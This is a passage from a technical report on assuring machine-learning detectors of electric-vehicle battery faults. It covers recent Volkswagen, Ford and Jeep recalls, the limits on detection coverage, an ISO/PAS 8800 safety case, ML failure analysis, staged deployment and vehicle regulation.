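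A further recall, 26V-630, dated 30 September 2026, covered 22,524 vehicles (Recall Atlas, *Volkswagen recall*, 2026). The cars are ID.4s of model years 2023 to 2026 that were not part of the earlier battery recalls (Johnson, *Volkswagen recalls more than 22,500 ID.4 EVs*, 2026). Volkswagen did not know the root cause and had no remedy yet, but believed that charging above 80% could trigger a fire.

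If those cars were outside the January recall, they should already have had the detection software, because Volkswagen said in January that every ID.4 outside the recall had it. Volkswagen would then be limiting the charge on cars that its detector was monitoring, which suggests that it doesn't consider the detector sufficient. This is an inference from two documents, and Volkswagen has not reported that the software missed anything.

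The 22 claims that Volkswagen cites are weaker evidence than they look, because they probably cover the whole model, and some of the cars may never have had the detector. The claims run from 18 January 2024. According to WardsAuto's account of the earlier recalls, Volkswagen learned of a fire in Illinois that day. The company had begun building ID.4s with the software only on 17 January, so the Illinois car can't have left the factory with it.

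The recall affects 72,668 cars of several models worldwide (Johnson, 2026, *Volkswagen recalls nearly 73,000 EVs due to faulty batteries*). In the US, Volkswagen told owners that it would apply the 80% charge limit remotely in late October unless they opted out. This protects owners who never read the letter, but those who opt out can still charge fully and get no added protection.

Under Porsche's recall of 2020 to 2024 Taycans (24V-732), dealers check the battery, replace any bad modules and install monitoring software. In its letter to owners, Porsche explains that if the software later finds a fault, the car displays a warning and immediately limits the charge to 80%. If nobody has fixed the fault after 180 days, the limit drops to 50%.

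This design works well for owners who are slow to act, because the car has already reduced the charge. As in the earlier battery example, it works only if a faulty cell is safe enough at 80% charge, in this case for six months. Volkswagen's suspicion about charging above 80% supports such a limit, but for its own cells, not Porsche's. The cap also doesn't protect against a fault that the software fails to detect.

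### Faults without a signal and faults below the threshold

Ford's two recordings fit two explanations that call for different remedies. One is a below-threshold fault, which changes the measurements too little to trigger an alarm. Engineers can catch more of these by lowering the threshold, averaging over a longer period or building a better model. The other is an unobservable fault, which leaves the measurements the same as a healthy cell's until it is too late to act, so no algorithm can find it in those measurements in time.

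Separator damage could produce a small voltage signal or none at all. A short circuit of 20,000 ohms leaks 0.2 milliamps at 4 volts, or about 0.01% of the charge of a 50 ampere-hour cell per day. If the cell loses 8 millivolts for each 1% of charge, its voltage falls behind its neighbours' by about 0.08 millivolts a day. After two weeks the gap is about 1 millivolt, which normal differences between cells could easily hide. If the separator is thin or torn but the electrodes don't yet touch, no extra current flows and there is no gap to measure. The electrodes might then touch for the first time during a fast charge, and the cell could overheat within minutes.

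Unobservable faults put a ceiling on diagnostic coverage. If a share *u* of dangerous faults gives no signal before the deadline, and the detector raises an alarm on a share *α* of healthy batteries, then

detection rate ≤ (1 − *u*) + *u* × *α*

The last term counts false alarms that happen to coincide with a real fault. With *u* at 30% and *α* at 0.1%, the detection rate cannot exceed about 70%, however much data is used for training, so the detector would stay in ISO 26262's low coverage class. Raising that maximum requires a new measurement, such as a gas or pressure sensor in the pack, or a change that makes the undetected fault less dangerous, such as a permanent charge limit.

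Ford reports only that no anomaly was present that would have triggered the software, which leaves open whether the scores contained no sign of the fault or the threshold was too high to detect it. To help distinguish these explanations, engineers could use the raw scores to rank each of the two vented packs among 10,000 healthy ones by its highest score in the last month before venting. If the score contains no information about the fault, each pack has a 1% chance of landing in the top 1%, and the chance that both do is 1 in 10,000. Finding both there would mean that a signal existed and the threshold was too high to use it. Lowering the threshold that far would still flag 1% of healthy packs every month.

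If both packs ranked in the middle, that score would be useless for this fault, but another calculation on the same data might still work. The June scans showed the shifted electrodes three months before anyone recognised them. An engineer who calls a fault unobservable should therefore say which measurements and methods the claim covers. Two packs are also far too few to estimate *u*, and both come from cars that vented despite the software, so the sample includes only faults the software missed.

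### Vehicles that the recall left out

A detector protects only the cars that have it, and all three carmakers had to add vehicles after their first assessment of which ones were at risk.

| Recall | US vehicles | Reason for the new or larger recall |
|---|---|---|
| Jeep 24V-720, September 2024 | 154,032 | Fires outside the 2023 recall, and in vehicles with its software |
| Jeep 25V-741, October 2025 | 320,068, including those above | Ten fires outside 24V-720, and nine in vehicles with its software |
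| Ford 25V-789, November 2025 | 20,558 | Venting in Kugas with the software |
| Ford 26V-091, February to July 2026 | 25,237 more | Venting in two newer Kugas, missing battery records, new supplier data |
| Volkswagen 25V-836, December 2025 | 311, then 629 | Modules with shifted electrodes, then more of them |
| Volkswagen 26V-028, January 2026 | 670 | A second cause of shifted electrodes |
| Volkswagen 26V-030, January 2026 | 43,881 | Fires without a known cause |
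| Volkswagen 26V-630, September 2026 | 22,524 | Review of cars outside the earlier recalls |

The Volkswagen rows can't simply be added up, because some cars fall under more than one of the first three recalls.

Each carmaker first used production records to identify the affected cars, so the accuracy of its list depended on how well it understood the cause. Ford first attributed the problem to cells made before April 2023. After the two newer Kugas vented in December 2025, it moved the date to October 2024, when the supplier had added a quality control. In April 2026 it added cars whose battery records were incomplete. In July it added cars with certain cells made after the quality control was introduced, because the supplier's manufacturing data suggested that these cells might also have damaged separators.

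For Jeep, the boundary mattered as much as the detector. Ten of the 19 fires that FCA counted in October 2025 were outside it, so even a perfect detector in the recalled vehicles would have left more than half of them unprevented. In general,

share of dangerous faults caught = share inside the recall × share of those vehicles updated × detection rate

If a recall includes half of the dangerous batteries, owners take 80% of those vehicles to a dealer, and the software detects 90% of the faults, then the programme catches 36% of the dangerous batteries. Improving only the detection rate could raise that figure to 40% at most.

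Volkswagen's January recall avoids much of this problem by including every ID.4 without the software, whatever its cells' production date. Including them all is the better default when the cause is unknown, because installing the software on another car costs little compared with a battery. It also brings in many more healthy cars, so the false-alarm rate has to be low enough that dealers don't replace good modules.

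### Why fires per updated vehicle are not a miss rate

Nine fires among 154,032 Jeeps is about six per 100,000, which sounds like a detector that almost never fails. But nearly all of those vehicles had nothing for the software to find. The miss rate is the share of dangerous defects that the software fails to flag in time, and the number of fires depends on two other quantities as well:

fires per updated vehicle = *p* × *m* × *b*

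- *p* is the share of updated vehicles with a dangerous defect
- *m* is the miss rate
- *b* is the share of missed defects that cause a fire during the period counted

FCA's estimate for this recall puts *p* at 1%, or about 1,540 vehicles. The table assumes that dealers updated every vehicle.

| Share of missed defects that caused a fire by October 2025 | Miss rate implied by nine fires |
|---|---|
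| 100% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 6% |
| 1% | 58% |

The miss rates would be one-fifth as high if FCA's later estimate of 5% also holds for these vehicles, and twice as high if dealers updated only half of them. The nine fires are therefore compatible with either an excellent detector or a poor one.

Comparing the updated vehicles with those that had no software doesn't show how many fires the software prevented, because the groups differ in other ways. The third recall added about 166,000 vehicles without the software to the second, and FCA counted ten fires among them. That is about six per 100,000, roughly the same rate as in the updated vehicles. If the groups were otherwise alike, the software would have prevented almost no fires. But if dangerous defects were ten times as common in the earlier cells, it would have prevented about 90% of the fires. FCA may also have counted fires outside the US,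 while the vehicle numbers are for the US only.

The two groups also had only nine and ten fires. With so few, the true rate in the updated group could be anywhere from about a third of the other group's to more than two and a half times as high, so we can't tell from these counts whether the software prevents 60% of fires or none.

An absence of fires is hard to interpret for the same reason. All seven of the Ford ventings were in Europe, but zero cases among 20,558 US vehicles is still compatible with a true rate of 15 per 100,000, more than twice the figure for the updated Jeeps. Ford was therefore right not to exempt its US vehicles.

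### What the software caught

Ford's dealers replaced packs after the software found cell anomalies and stopped the charging, and none of those packs vented. Ford began taking them apart in October 2025, but by mid-November had learned nothing new from them about the cause.

Packs that set off an alarm but did not catch fire could be successes, in which stopping the charge prevented a fire, or false alarms in batteries that would never have vented. Separator damage in these packs would suggest that the alarms were successes, though a damaged separator doesn't always lead to a fire. FCA does not report how many batteries its dealers replaced after an alarm, so the Jeep filings can't be used to compare the number of faults the software caught with the nine fires.

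Flagged packs are also much easier to study than missed ones, because they reach the laboratory whole and with their data. A missed pack may arrive burned or not arrive at all. Fire doesn't always destroy the evidence. Samsung SDI identified the defect in a Jeep pack that had burned, and Volkswagen's supplier found the shifted electrodes in damaged modules. Still, engineers who learn mostly from flagged packs will mostly improve at detecting the kinds of faults they already detect.

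One remedy is to open unflagged packs from the same production batches as the packs that vented. If one pack in 50 in such a batch is defective and the software catches half of the defects, engineers would have to open about 100 unflagged packs to find one missed defect. In the earlier fleet-wide example, they would have to open about 4,000. Ford can usually trace a vehicle's cells to their production date, but not for every car, because some records are missing.

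The other remedy is to get the data out of the car before a fire. Ford had control-unit data for only two of the five cars it examined. If each car had uploaded its cell voltages after every charge, engineers could have checked the data from all seven cars in the weeks before venting for signals, including ones the software was not designed to look for.

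## Writing the safety case and keeping it valid after release

FCA learned that its first battery software was ineffective when Jeeps that had received it caught fire. A manufacturer can look for such weaknesses earlier by writing the safety case before release and stating in it which findings would prove the case wrong.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in road vehicles. It closes a gap for telemetry detectors because ISO 21448 covers only functions that depend on situational awareness. ISO/PAS 8800 also applies, according to its introduction, to an engine control unit that uses AI to improve its own performance. It covers AI that serves as a safety mechanism as well. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, consider ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 sufficient for a system without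 complex sensors such as cameras. Their example is a learned estimator of a battery's state of charge.

For a battery detector, ISO/PAS 8800 would apply to the network that computes the anomaly score, while ISO 26262 would still apply to the voltage sensors, the charge cap and the conventional code that filters the sensor readings.

ISO decided that AI has too many uses for detailed requirements that would ensure a low risk in all of them. Each manufacturer therefore writes its own assurance argument. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through an example for the British standards body BSI, in which a network has to recognise stop signs. The steps are:

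- The safety analysis sets the number of stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. From this the engineers derive a requirement to detect a sign within 80 metres in 95% of video frames.
- They translate this and two related requirements into a minimum score for the network, and list the ranges of rain, fog, glare and damage over which it must reach that score.
- They write requirements for the data. The example uses German road images for a car meant for Britain, so the engineers remove signs that do not exist on British roads.
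- People who took no part in development build a separate test set with deliberately difficult cases, such as half-hidden signs in fog.

A battery team can follow the same steps, starting from the number of missed faults it can accept, but the score Hawkins uses is less suitable for an anomaly detector. Mean average precision, like AUC-PR, summarises performance over all thresholds, so a network could reach the minimum score and still miss too many signs at the threshold used in the car. Hawkins does require a justification that the minimum satisfies the original requirements. For an anomaly detector, it is simpler to require a detection rate and a false-alarm rate at the threshold that will go into service.

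The ISO document's guidance on metrics and threshold design is in a part about supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Detectors that learn only from healthy vehicles have no such labels, so their developers will have to adapt the guidance. Developers of detectors that run on a server will also have to adapt it somewhat, because the document covers the effects on the vehicle of AI outside it, such as field monitoring, but not the development of that AI. A manufacturer can still use the document as a reference if no other guidance exists.

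ISO 21448 is useful for analysing missed faults, even where it does not formally apply. It separates known risks from unknown ones and calls a circumstance that exposes a weakness a "triggering condition". For a detector that needs a cell's resting voltage, one triggering condition is an owner who drives every night and never leaves the battery at rest. A 20,000-ohm short circuit too faint to detect is a known weakness if the engineers have calculated its effect. The Kugas that vented without a detected anomaly revealed a weakness that Ford apparently had not known about.

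Manufacturers following the standard should also keep looking for unknown hazards after release. Fertig, Chandra Sekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings*, built an anomaly detector for that purpose. It learns without labels how tracked objects normally move, and flags unusual tracks. It never intervenes, but engineers can study the flagged cases later. Fertig and colleagues tested it on artificial anomalies because they knew of no public dataset with labelled real ones.

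### Reaching an ASIL with a learned element

Doubts about combining ISO 26262 with machine learning are older than ISO/PAS 8800. In 2017, *An Analysis of ISO 26262* pointed out that the standard assumes a complete specification of what each piece of software should do, and that a training set is no substitute. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, estimated the effect on the standard's verification and testing methods. Without a specification, engineers lose about half of these methods, weighted by how strongly ISO recommends them. With a specification but a model that nobody can interpret, they keep 97% of the testing methods but only 26% of the verification methods.

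Salay and Czarnecki suggest partial specifications. A tester can check whether a network meets the requirement "flag any internal short circuit below 2,000 ohms within three days", even if nobody can interpret the network, but "flag any battery that looks unusual" is too vague to test.

ISO/PAS 8800 supplies much of the missing guidance on data and testing. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) describes it as the most comprehensive guidance on the risks of machine learning, but finds that the existing standards together still do not fully cover the limitations of neural networks. In *Safety Integrity of Machine Learning in Automotive Software* (2025), CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, objects that ISO does not define how an AI system reaches a given ASIL. ISO 26262 lists recommended methods for ordinary code at each level, but there is no equivalent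 list for learned models.

CARIAD adds three phases to the life cycle, for preparing data, training the model and deploying it, and defines properties such as robustness for the output of each. It rates test methods by how effectively they establish those properties, as in IEC 61508, and more effective methods justify a higher ASIL. Volkswagen teams already use this scheme. It makes the work of different teams comparable, but the ratings don't measure how often a model detects faults. A team could apply the most rigorous methods to short circuits made on a test bench and still know little about how well its model detects damaged separators.

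*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) raises a different objection. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already divided the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component, but there is no settled way to do this for automated driving. This is easier for a battery detector because the fault rate and the coverage largely determine the residual risk.

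Another approach avoids giving the AI component a high ASIL. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes pairing an AI component that performs an ASIL D function with a safe state and a simple monitor verified to, for example, ASIL B. Under the usual split of an ASIL D requirement, however, a monitor at ASIL B leaves the AI component at ASIL B too. The AI component has no safety requirements only if the monitor meets the full ASIL D requirement.

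Skoglund and colleagues add that the monitor must be able to intervene in every failure mode of the complex component, or some safety requirements stay with that component. For a battery detector, this condition is easy to meet for false alarms, since a simple rule can limit what an alarm triggers. It is nearly impossible to meet for missed faults, because a simple monitor that noticed every fault the detector missed would make the detector unnecessary.

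ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision on 10 February 2026, and on 16 March it abandoned the proposal for *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* (2026). It is now developing a full International Standard instead. On 7 October 2026 it registered two projects, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026), on definitions, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026), on general requirements. The new Part 2 is to apply to any AI technology, with room for later parts on particular methods such as machine learning, so an answer to the ASIL question may have to wait for those. In June 2026 ISO also began work on *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026) and on a report about applying ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive use cases (ISO, 2026).

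### A safety case for the slow battery fault

This example uses invented figures for a fleet of one million cars. Each year 500 packs develop an internal short circuit that grows over several days. If owners could charge fully, one in ten of these packs would catch fire, causing 50 fires a year. The manufacturer currently caps every car at 80% charge and wants to lift the cap on cars in which a nightly server check finds nothing. If the check flags a car, the cap returns until a workshop has examined the battery.

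The top claim is that, with the detector operating, full charging leads to at most ten fires a year in this fleet from slowly growing short circuits. This is much narrower than "the battery shall not catch fire", which *Automotive Battery Pack Standards and Design Characteristics* (2025) lists as a typical ASIL D safety goal. Crash damage, charger faults and sudden defects need other protection. The limit of ten has to come from the vehicle's hazard analysis, which ISO leaves outside ISO/PAS 8800, and a regulator could reasonably ask why extra driving range justifies ten fires a year.

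Four of the sub-claims multiply together:

| Sub-claim | Share assumed |
|---|---|
| The fault shows in the data before the deadline | 95% |
| The detector flags a fault that shows, in time | 95% |
| The detector is working, or the car has already restored the cap | 98% |
| The cap takes effect in time and prevents the fire | 97% |
| All four | 86% |

The remaining 14% is 71 packs a year, or about seven fires, so the top claim holds. If only 70% of the faults show in the data, the total drops to 63% and the prediction rises to 18 fires. The case must also claim that false alarms stay within their limit and that the figures hold for every group of vehicles, because the calculation covers neither.

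Each claim in the safety case needs evidence and a record of the doubts that would defeat it. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) uses Assurance 2.0, a method that includes these doubts, called "defeaters", in the argument itself.

Only field faults can support the claim that the fault shows in the data. A bench test that puts a resistor across a cell can't produce a fault without a signal, because the resistor always draws current. The team needs recorded data from packs whose defects were found without the detector. Engineers who know a pack is defective will probably find something odd in its data, so they should rank the data blind, mixed with data from healthy packs. Ford's two recordings without a triggering anomaly are the obvious reason to doubt the claim. A few such packs among the first few dozen would defeat the 95% claim.

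The safety case claims that the detector catches the fault in time. The evidence is the test on vehicles the model was not trained on, with the threshold fixed beforehand and bench faults included. The claim fails if the mix of faults on the road differs from the mix in the test, for example because the cell supplier changes its separator. The team therefore has to limit the claim to named cell types and production periods, and reassess it when either changes.

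**False alarms stay within budget.** The budget is one false alarm a year per 1,000 healthy cars, or about 1,000 workshop visits, compared with some 450 real faults flagged. The main evidence comes from running the detector on customer cars before its alarms have any effect. A heatwave or a software update could push false alarms over budget by raising many cars' scores at once. An overloaded workshop may then start to dismiss alarms without opening packs, which weakens the protection even though the detector still works.

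One claim in the safety case is that the detector's performance figures hold on every vehicle. *Regime-Aware Physics-Guided Early Warning of Lithium-Ion Battery Thermal Runaway Using Thermo-Mechanical Signals* (2026) reports that weak generalisation and poor robustness under changing conditions remain common in battery-warning research. Real faults are too rare to test each climate, age group and cell supplier separately. The team can instead add the same small voltage losses to healthy recordings from each group and compare the smallest loss the detector catches in each. This test cannot reveal whether a real fault looks different in an old cell.

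**The reaction comes in time and is sufficient.** Engineers can time the steps from the nightly upload to the restored cap. Showing that 80% is low enough requires laboratory tests on defective cells, held at that charge for as long as owners typically wait for a workshop. The claim would fail if a defect became dangerous in two days instead of six, or if owners could switch the cap off.

**Someone notices when the detector fails.** An anomaly score stuck at a low value looks the same as a healthy battery's score. Skoglund and colleagues treat their learned estimator as a sensor and check it for the usual sensor failures: values out of range, a constant offset, a value that sticks within the valid range, and oscillation. The same checks suit an anomaly score. Each night the server can also score a stored recording of a real fault, which should raise an alarm. This test may miss failures that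 affect single cars, because the recording passes through the server but not through a car's sensors and modem.

### Analysing the learning pipeline for failures

A test can miss an error that the developers built into both the model and the test data. *Introducing The ML FMEA*, by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, describes how to look for such errors by analysing the process that produces the model. FMEA stands for failure mode and effects analysis, which carmakers have long used on production lines. Torc Robotics, a developer of self-driving trucks, worked with the testing company TÜV Rheinland to adapt it to eleven steps of machine learning, from requesting data to analysing feedback from the field. For each step, the published template lists possible failures, their causes and known remedies.

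Some rows for the battery detector might be:

| Step | Failure | Control | Claim affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request data | All recordings come from one summer | Fix seasons, climates and ages in the request | Every vehicle |
| Ingest data | Software fills gaps with the last value, so a cell looks steady | Mark gaps and refuse to score long ones | Failure noticed |
| Validate data | An outlier filter deletes the readings that show the fault | Run the filter on recorded faults | Fault shows |
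| Train model | Defective cars count as healthy | Remove cars with later battery complaints | Caught in time |
| Deploy model | Conversion for the target computer shifts the scores | Compare scores before and after | False alarms |
| Analyse feedback | Workshops open only flagged packs | Open some unflagged packs | Caught in time |

Schmitt and colleagues recommend automated outlier checks as a remedy. This is good advice for a network that recognises objects, but an outlier in an anomaly detector's data may be the fault it should detect. A team that copied the template without considering its own purpose could introduce a failure by filtering out such faults.

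Deployment errors are easier to quantify. Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems*, converted a network that estimates an electric motor's rotor position to run on an automotive chip. They limited the total conversion error to one degree, and more than 95% of measured errors were under a third of that limit. For a detector with normally distributed scores and a threshold of 3.72, a conversion that raised every score by 0.1 would increase false alarms by nearly half.

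In the traditional method, engineers rate each failure's severity, how often it occurs and how hard it is to notice, usually from 1 to 10, then multiply the three ratings. A failure of the outlier filter might score 9 × 5 × 8, or 360, then fall to 9 × 5 × 2, or 90, once a test on recorded faults makes it easy to notice. But a nuisance rated 3 × 5 × 6 scores 90, which is higher than the 60 for a rare cause of fires rated 10 × 2 × 3. Teams should therefore review every failure with a high severity rating, whatever its product.

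Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *The ML FMEA in Action*, found the traditional rating criteria ambiguous for machine learning and wrote new ones. They also added a step zero for defining the problem and its hazards, and a step for establishing the correct labels. For batteries, this labelling step covers deciding which opened packs count as defective. An assessor can judge from the analysis how carefully a team worked, and the analysis can uncover doubts for the safety case, but it doesn't measure how many faults the detector catches.

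The evidence table below follows from the claims. Each sample size is the smallest that supports its assumed share at 95% confidence if every trial succeeds.

| Evidence | Acceptance test | Who produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Field faults | 59 defective packs, found without the detector; blind reviewers see a signal before the deadline in all | Field quality team and cell supplier |
| Detection test | Faults in 59 unseen vehicles; all flagged before the deadline at the frozen threshold | Test team separate from the developers |
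| False-alarm trial | At most 16 healthy cars flagged in 25,000 car-years | Fleet data team |
| Comparison of vehicle groups | Smallest detectable voltage loss in each group at most 20% above the fleet's | Test team |
| Charge cap | 99 defective cells held at 80% for 30 days; none overheats | Battery laboratory |
| Reaction time | Cap active within an hour of a flag on every connected test car | Vehicle software team |
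| Failure drills | 149 trials with a dead modem, stuck score or stopped server; cap restored within a day in all | Functional safety team |
| ML FMEA | Tested control for every failure with severity 9 or 10 | Developers with a safety engineer |
| Review of the whole argument | Every open doubt has an owner and a date | Independent assessor |

Even when all of these pass, each of the four shares in the product has up to a 5% chance of having passed its test by luck, so confidence that all four hold could be as low as 80%.

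### Releasing the detector in stages

In the first stage, silent running, the detector scores customers' cars but sends its alarms only to engineers. All cars keep the 80% cap, so nobody relies on the detector yet. If it flags a battery, the engineers still have to act, because they have reason to believe that someone may be driving a dangerous car.

A three-month trial on 100,000 cars gives 25,000 car-years of data. At the permitted rate, the detector would produce an average of 25 false alarms. If it flags at most 16 healthy cars, the team can state with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate is within the permitted limit. A detector with half the permitted rate would pass this test about 87% of the time. Three months cannot cover both summer and winter, so the team should repeat the trial in the other season.

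The trial provides much weaker evidence about missed faults. About 12 packs would develop the defect during the trial, and catching all 12 would support a detection rate of only 78%.

In the next stage, the manufacturer lifts the cap on a small part of the fleet. With 10,000 cars, a detector that had stopped working altogether would allow about one fire in two years, compared with 50 a year in the full fleet. A small first release therefore limits the harm, but it also means that an absence of fires is almost no evidence that the detector works. The decision to expand has to rest on measurements that accumulate faster, such as the alarm rate, the nightly score of the stored fault and the time each car takes to restore its cap. Schmitt and colleagues also recommend a way to return to the previous software, with its known limitations, which for the first release means returning to the cap.

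### Watching the fleet in service

Calibration drift appears in the scores long before it appears in the alarms. Suppose 5,000 cars in the fleet have the same cell supplier, climate and software version, and each gets one score a night. At the budgeted rate, they raise about five false alarms a year. If an update shifts all their scores up by 0.5 standard deviations, they raise about 47 a year, or one every eight days, an increase that could take weeks to notice. A downward shift of the same size cuts the number to less than one a year.

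The team can instead count the cars that exceed a much lower level, which only 1% of healthy scores exceeded at release. On a normal night, 50 of the 5,000 cars exceed it. After the upward shift about 170 do, and after the downward shift about 12 do, so either change shows within a night or two. The downward shift matters more for safety because it makes the detector miss more faults. Recalibration can correct a harmless shift, but someone first has to establish that the shift is harmless.

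Checking the detector's inputs also helps, within limits. Scholz and colleagues tested four methods for recognising inputs unlike the training data, including distances from an average and a histogram score. Each worked better on some disturbances than on others, and none detected every type. They recommend combining such methods with plausibility checks and monitoring the model, the system around it and the whole vehicle.

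A server can't send a command to a car it can't reach, so the car needs its own rule for loss of connection. A robust arrangement is a permission that expires. Each night the server confirms that the battery looks healthy, and the car allows a full charge only while it holds a recent confirmation. Suppose a defect starts on day 0, becomes dangerous on day 6, and the car loses its connection just after a confirmation on day 2.

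| Permission lasts | Cap returns | Margin before the danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Day 3 | 3 days |
| 3 days | Day 5 | 1 day |
| 7 days | Day 9 | None, 3 days too late |

This inconveniences owners who park underground. If 2% of cars are out of contact for more than a day at any time, a one-day permission limits 20,000 healthy cars to 80%. A long server failure would limit the entire fleet, as would ending the online service when the cars are old. Managers will be tempted to lengthen the permission for convenience, so any change to it needs the same approval as a change to the threshold.

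### Following up misses, approving changes and withdrawing the detector

When engineers review the data from a confirmed battery defect, they should record whether the fault left no signal, stayed below the threshold, arose while the car was out of contact or continued despite the cap. Each of these findings is evidence against a particular sub-claim. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), ISO/PAS 8800 recommends using weaknesses found in operation as an input to the safety requirements, so a review may also lead engineers to change a requirement.

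The safety case predicts about seven fires a year, or fewer than two a quarter. If the prediction is right, the chance of five or more fires in a quarter is about 3.5%, so a rule that starts an investigation at five would give a false warning about once in seven years. If only 70% of faults show in the data, the rule would trigger in about half of all quarters.

The types of faults missed can reveal an error in the assumptions sooner than the number of fires. In the invented case, 25 of the 71 unprotected packs have a fault that gives no signal, so about a third of the fires should come from such faults. If the first five fires all did, the team should reject the assumption that 95% of faults show in the data, because the chance of this happening under the original assumptions is about half a percent. This applies even though the total number of fires would still be within the prediction.

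Someone outside the development team must approve changes to the detector and any vehicle update that alters what the detector reads. New cell-balancing software, for example, can remove the voltage gap that the detector looks for, even if the detector's code stays the same. The approver should ask for results from the old and new versions on the same recorded faults. If the old version catches 57 of 59 and the new one 58, the new version may still miss a fault that the old one caught, and the team has to explain each such loss. The team must also keep adding new faults, because the old recordings become less independent as evidence with repeated comparisons.

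Approval can be quicker for a lower threshold than for a higher one. A lower threshold means some owners lose range and have to visit a workshop, so a safety engineer might approve it within a day. A higher threshold should require a new detection test, even when workshops are overloaded. Regulators' rules for software updates also apply.

The manufacturer should write down the conditions for withdrawing the detector before release, while nobody yet has to defend it. For this case they could be:

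- The stored fault fails to raise an alarm two nights in a row.
- Scores in a vehicle group fall, and nobody can explain the fall within a week.
- Five or more fires occur in a quarter.
- Reviews of confirmed defects show that clearly more than 5% leave no signal.
- The cell supplier changes a material or process that the detection test did not cover.

Withdrawing the detector means restoring the 80% cap, in the affected group or in the whole fleet. The detector should still keep running, because it finds some defective packs and its data may explain the misses. The manufacturer has to rehearse the withdrawal, including for cars that are out of contact and owners who have declined updates. Ford's owners needed their charge limit for about nine months, so the cap has to be tolerable for that long.

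## Meeting what regulators ask for

Laws differ on who outside a manufacturer sees its safety evidence and when. In Europe, an authority examines a new type of vehicle before it goes on sale. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA mostly steps in after something has gone wrong. China tests batteries before sale and then collects data from cars in service. A manufacturer selling the hypothetical million-car fleet in all these markets would have to describe the same detector differently in each.

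### Approval before sale under UN rules

Type approval, the European system, works on samples. A manufacturer gives a national authority its documents and a sample vehicle, a testing body runs the tests, and the certificate then covers every vehicle of that type. The manufacturer must also show that its production keeps matching the sample. Many of the technical requirements come from UN regulations, which the EU, Japan and others apply. Australia copies some of them into its own law. For example, the Australian Government's *Vehicle Standard (Australian Design Rule 109/00)* (2023) reproduces an earlier version of R100, the UN regulation on electric vehicles.

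Under R100, a car that is ready to drive must warn its driver of dangerous overheating in the battery (a thermal event). The manufacturer chooses the signals and limits that trigger the warning and explains them to the authority. A learned detector could provide the warning, because R100 does not prescribe how the software reaches its decision. However, the authority would need test results to judge an anomaly-score threshold of 3.72, whereas it can judge a temperature limit such as 70 °C directly.

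The latest revision of R100, the 05 series, covers thermal propagation, the spread of overheating from one cell to its neighbours. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R100* (2024), nine countries and the European Commission proposed it, and OICA, the international association of carmakers, asked for a longer transition. It entered into force in September 2025. It is expected to become mandatory for new vehicles in September 2027, according to *UTAC supports EV battery safety with thermal propagation testing* on the trade news site Auto Innovations.

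A parallel global rule, GTR 20, was due for a similar amendment in November 2026. GlobalAutoRegs describes two ways to comply. In the first, engineers overheat one cell, with a heater, nail or laser, for instance, and the car must give a warning five minutes before fire, explosion or smoke endangers the passenger compartment. In the second, the manufacturer documents the known risks and how it has reduced them.

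A five-minute warning gives people time to get out of a car, whereas the detector in the battery example looks for a defect up to six days before the cell becomes dangerous. Neither the warning nor the overheating test measures whether the detector finds these defects. A car could pass the test using a simple temperature limit even if its learned detector had missed every early defect. The risk-management route suits the learned detector better because the manufacturer could submit the whole safety case, including the coverage figures, although it does not have to include them.

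The rule also focuses on people inside the vehicle. A supplement to R100 extends it to driverless vehicles but exempts Category Y from the thermal propagation requirements, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R100*. Category Y vehicles carry only goods, so they have no occupants who need time to escape. A fire in one can still burn down the depot where it charges, just as a fire in an empty car can spread to the house above its garage.

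### Software updates and automated driving

A detector will change after approval, and UN Regulation No. 156 (R156) covers software updates. An authority audits the manufacturer's process for managing updates and issues a certificate valid for up to three years. For each update, the manufacturer records its purpose, which functions it may affect and whether it passed the manufacturer's own tests. If the update affects something the authority approved, the manufacturer must return to the authority before releasing it.

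R156 counts a change to configuration parameters as a software update, so it covers a new alarm threshold sent to the car. A new threshold on the manufacturer's server seems not to be covered, because nothing in the car changes, though the effect on the owner is the same. A manufacturer could raise the server's threshold during a heatwave to reduce the load on its workshops, miss more defects, and have no obvious duty under R156 to tell anyone. Even for an update inside the car, R156 doesn't require the manufacturer to check whether the new version misses a fault that the old one caught.

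Two further regulations apply when the detector supports a function that steers the car. R157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself under limited conditions, and R171 covers systems that steer and brake while the driver supervises. The EU brought R171 and the R100 changes into its vehicle law from 1 September 2025 (NQA, *EU Regulation 2025/1122*, 2025).

R157 requires the driving system to check itself continuously for failures. A learned detector that watches the steering could be part of this check, and the authority would then examine it when auditing the manufacturer's safety analysis. R157 also requires manufacturers to report critical incidents in service, and R171 requires them to report at least once a year. UN experts drafted a newer global rule on automated driving systems for a vote in June 2026. It builds on the same approach and would require a safety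 case, an audit of the company's safety management, physical tests and monitoring in service.

This is the closest UN rules come to the kind of argument set out for the slow battery fault. It applies to a detector only because of the function the detector supports. The same software monitoring the same steering in a car without automated driving would receive much less scrutiny.

### What the EU's AI Act leaves to vehicle law

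The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI safety components in products that need third-party checks. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component. An AI system now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers them. The provider decides the intended purpose. Software used solely for non-safety purposes such as service efficiency or convenience doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

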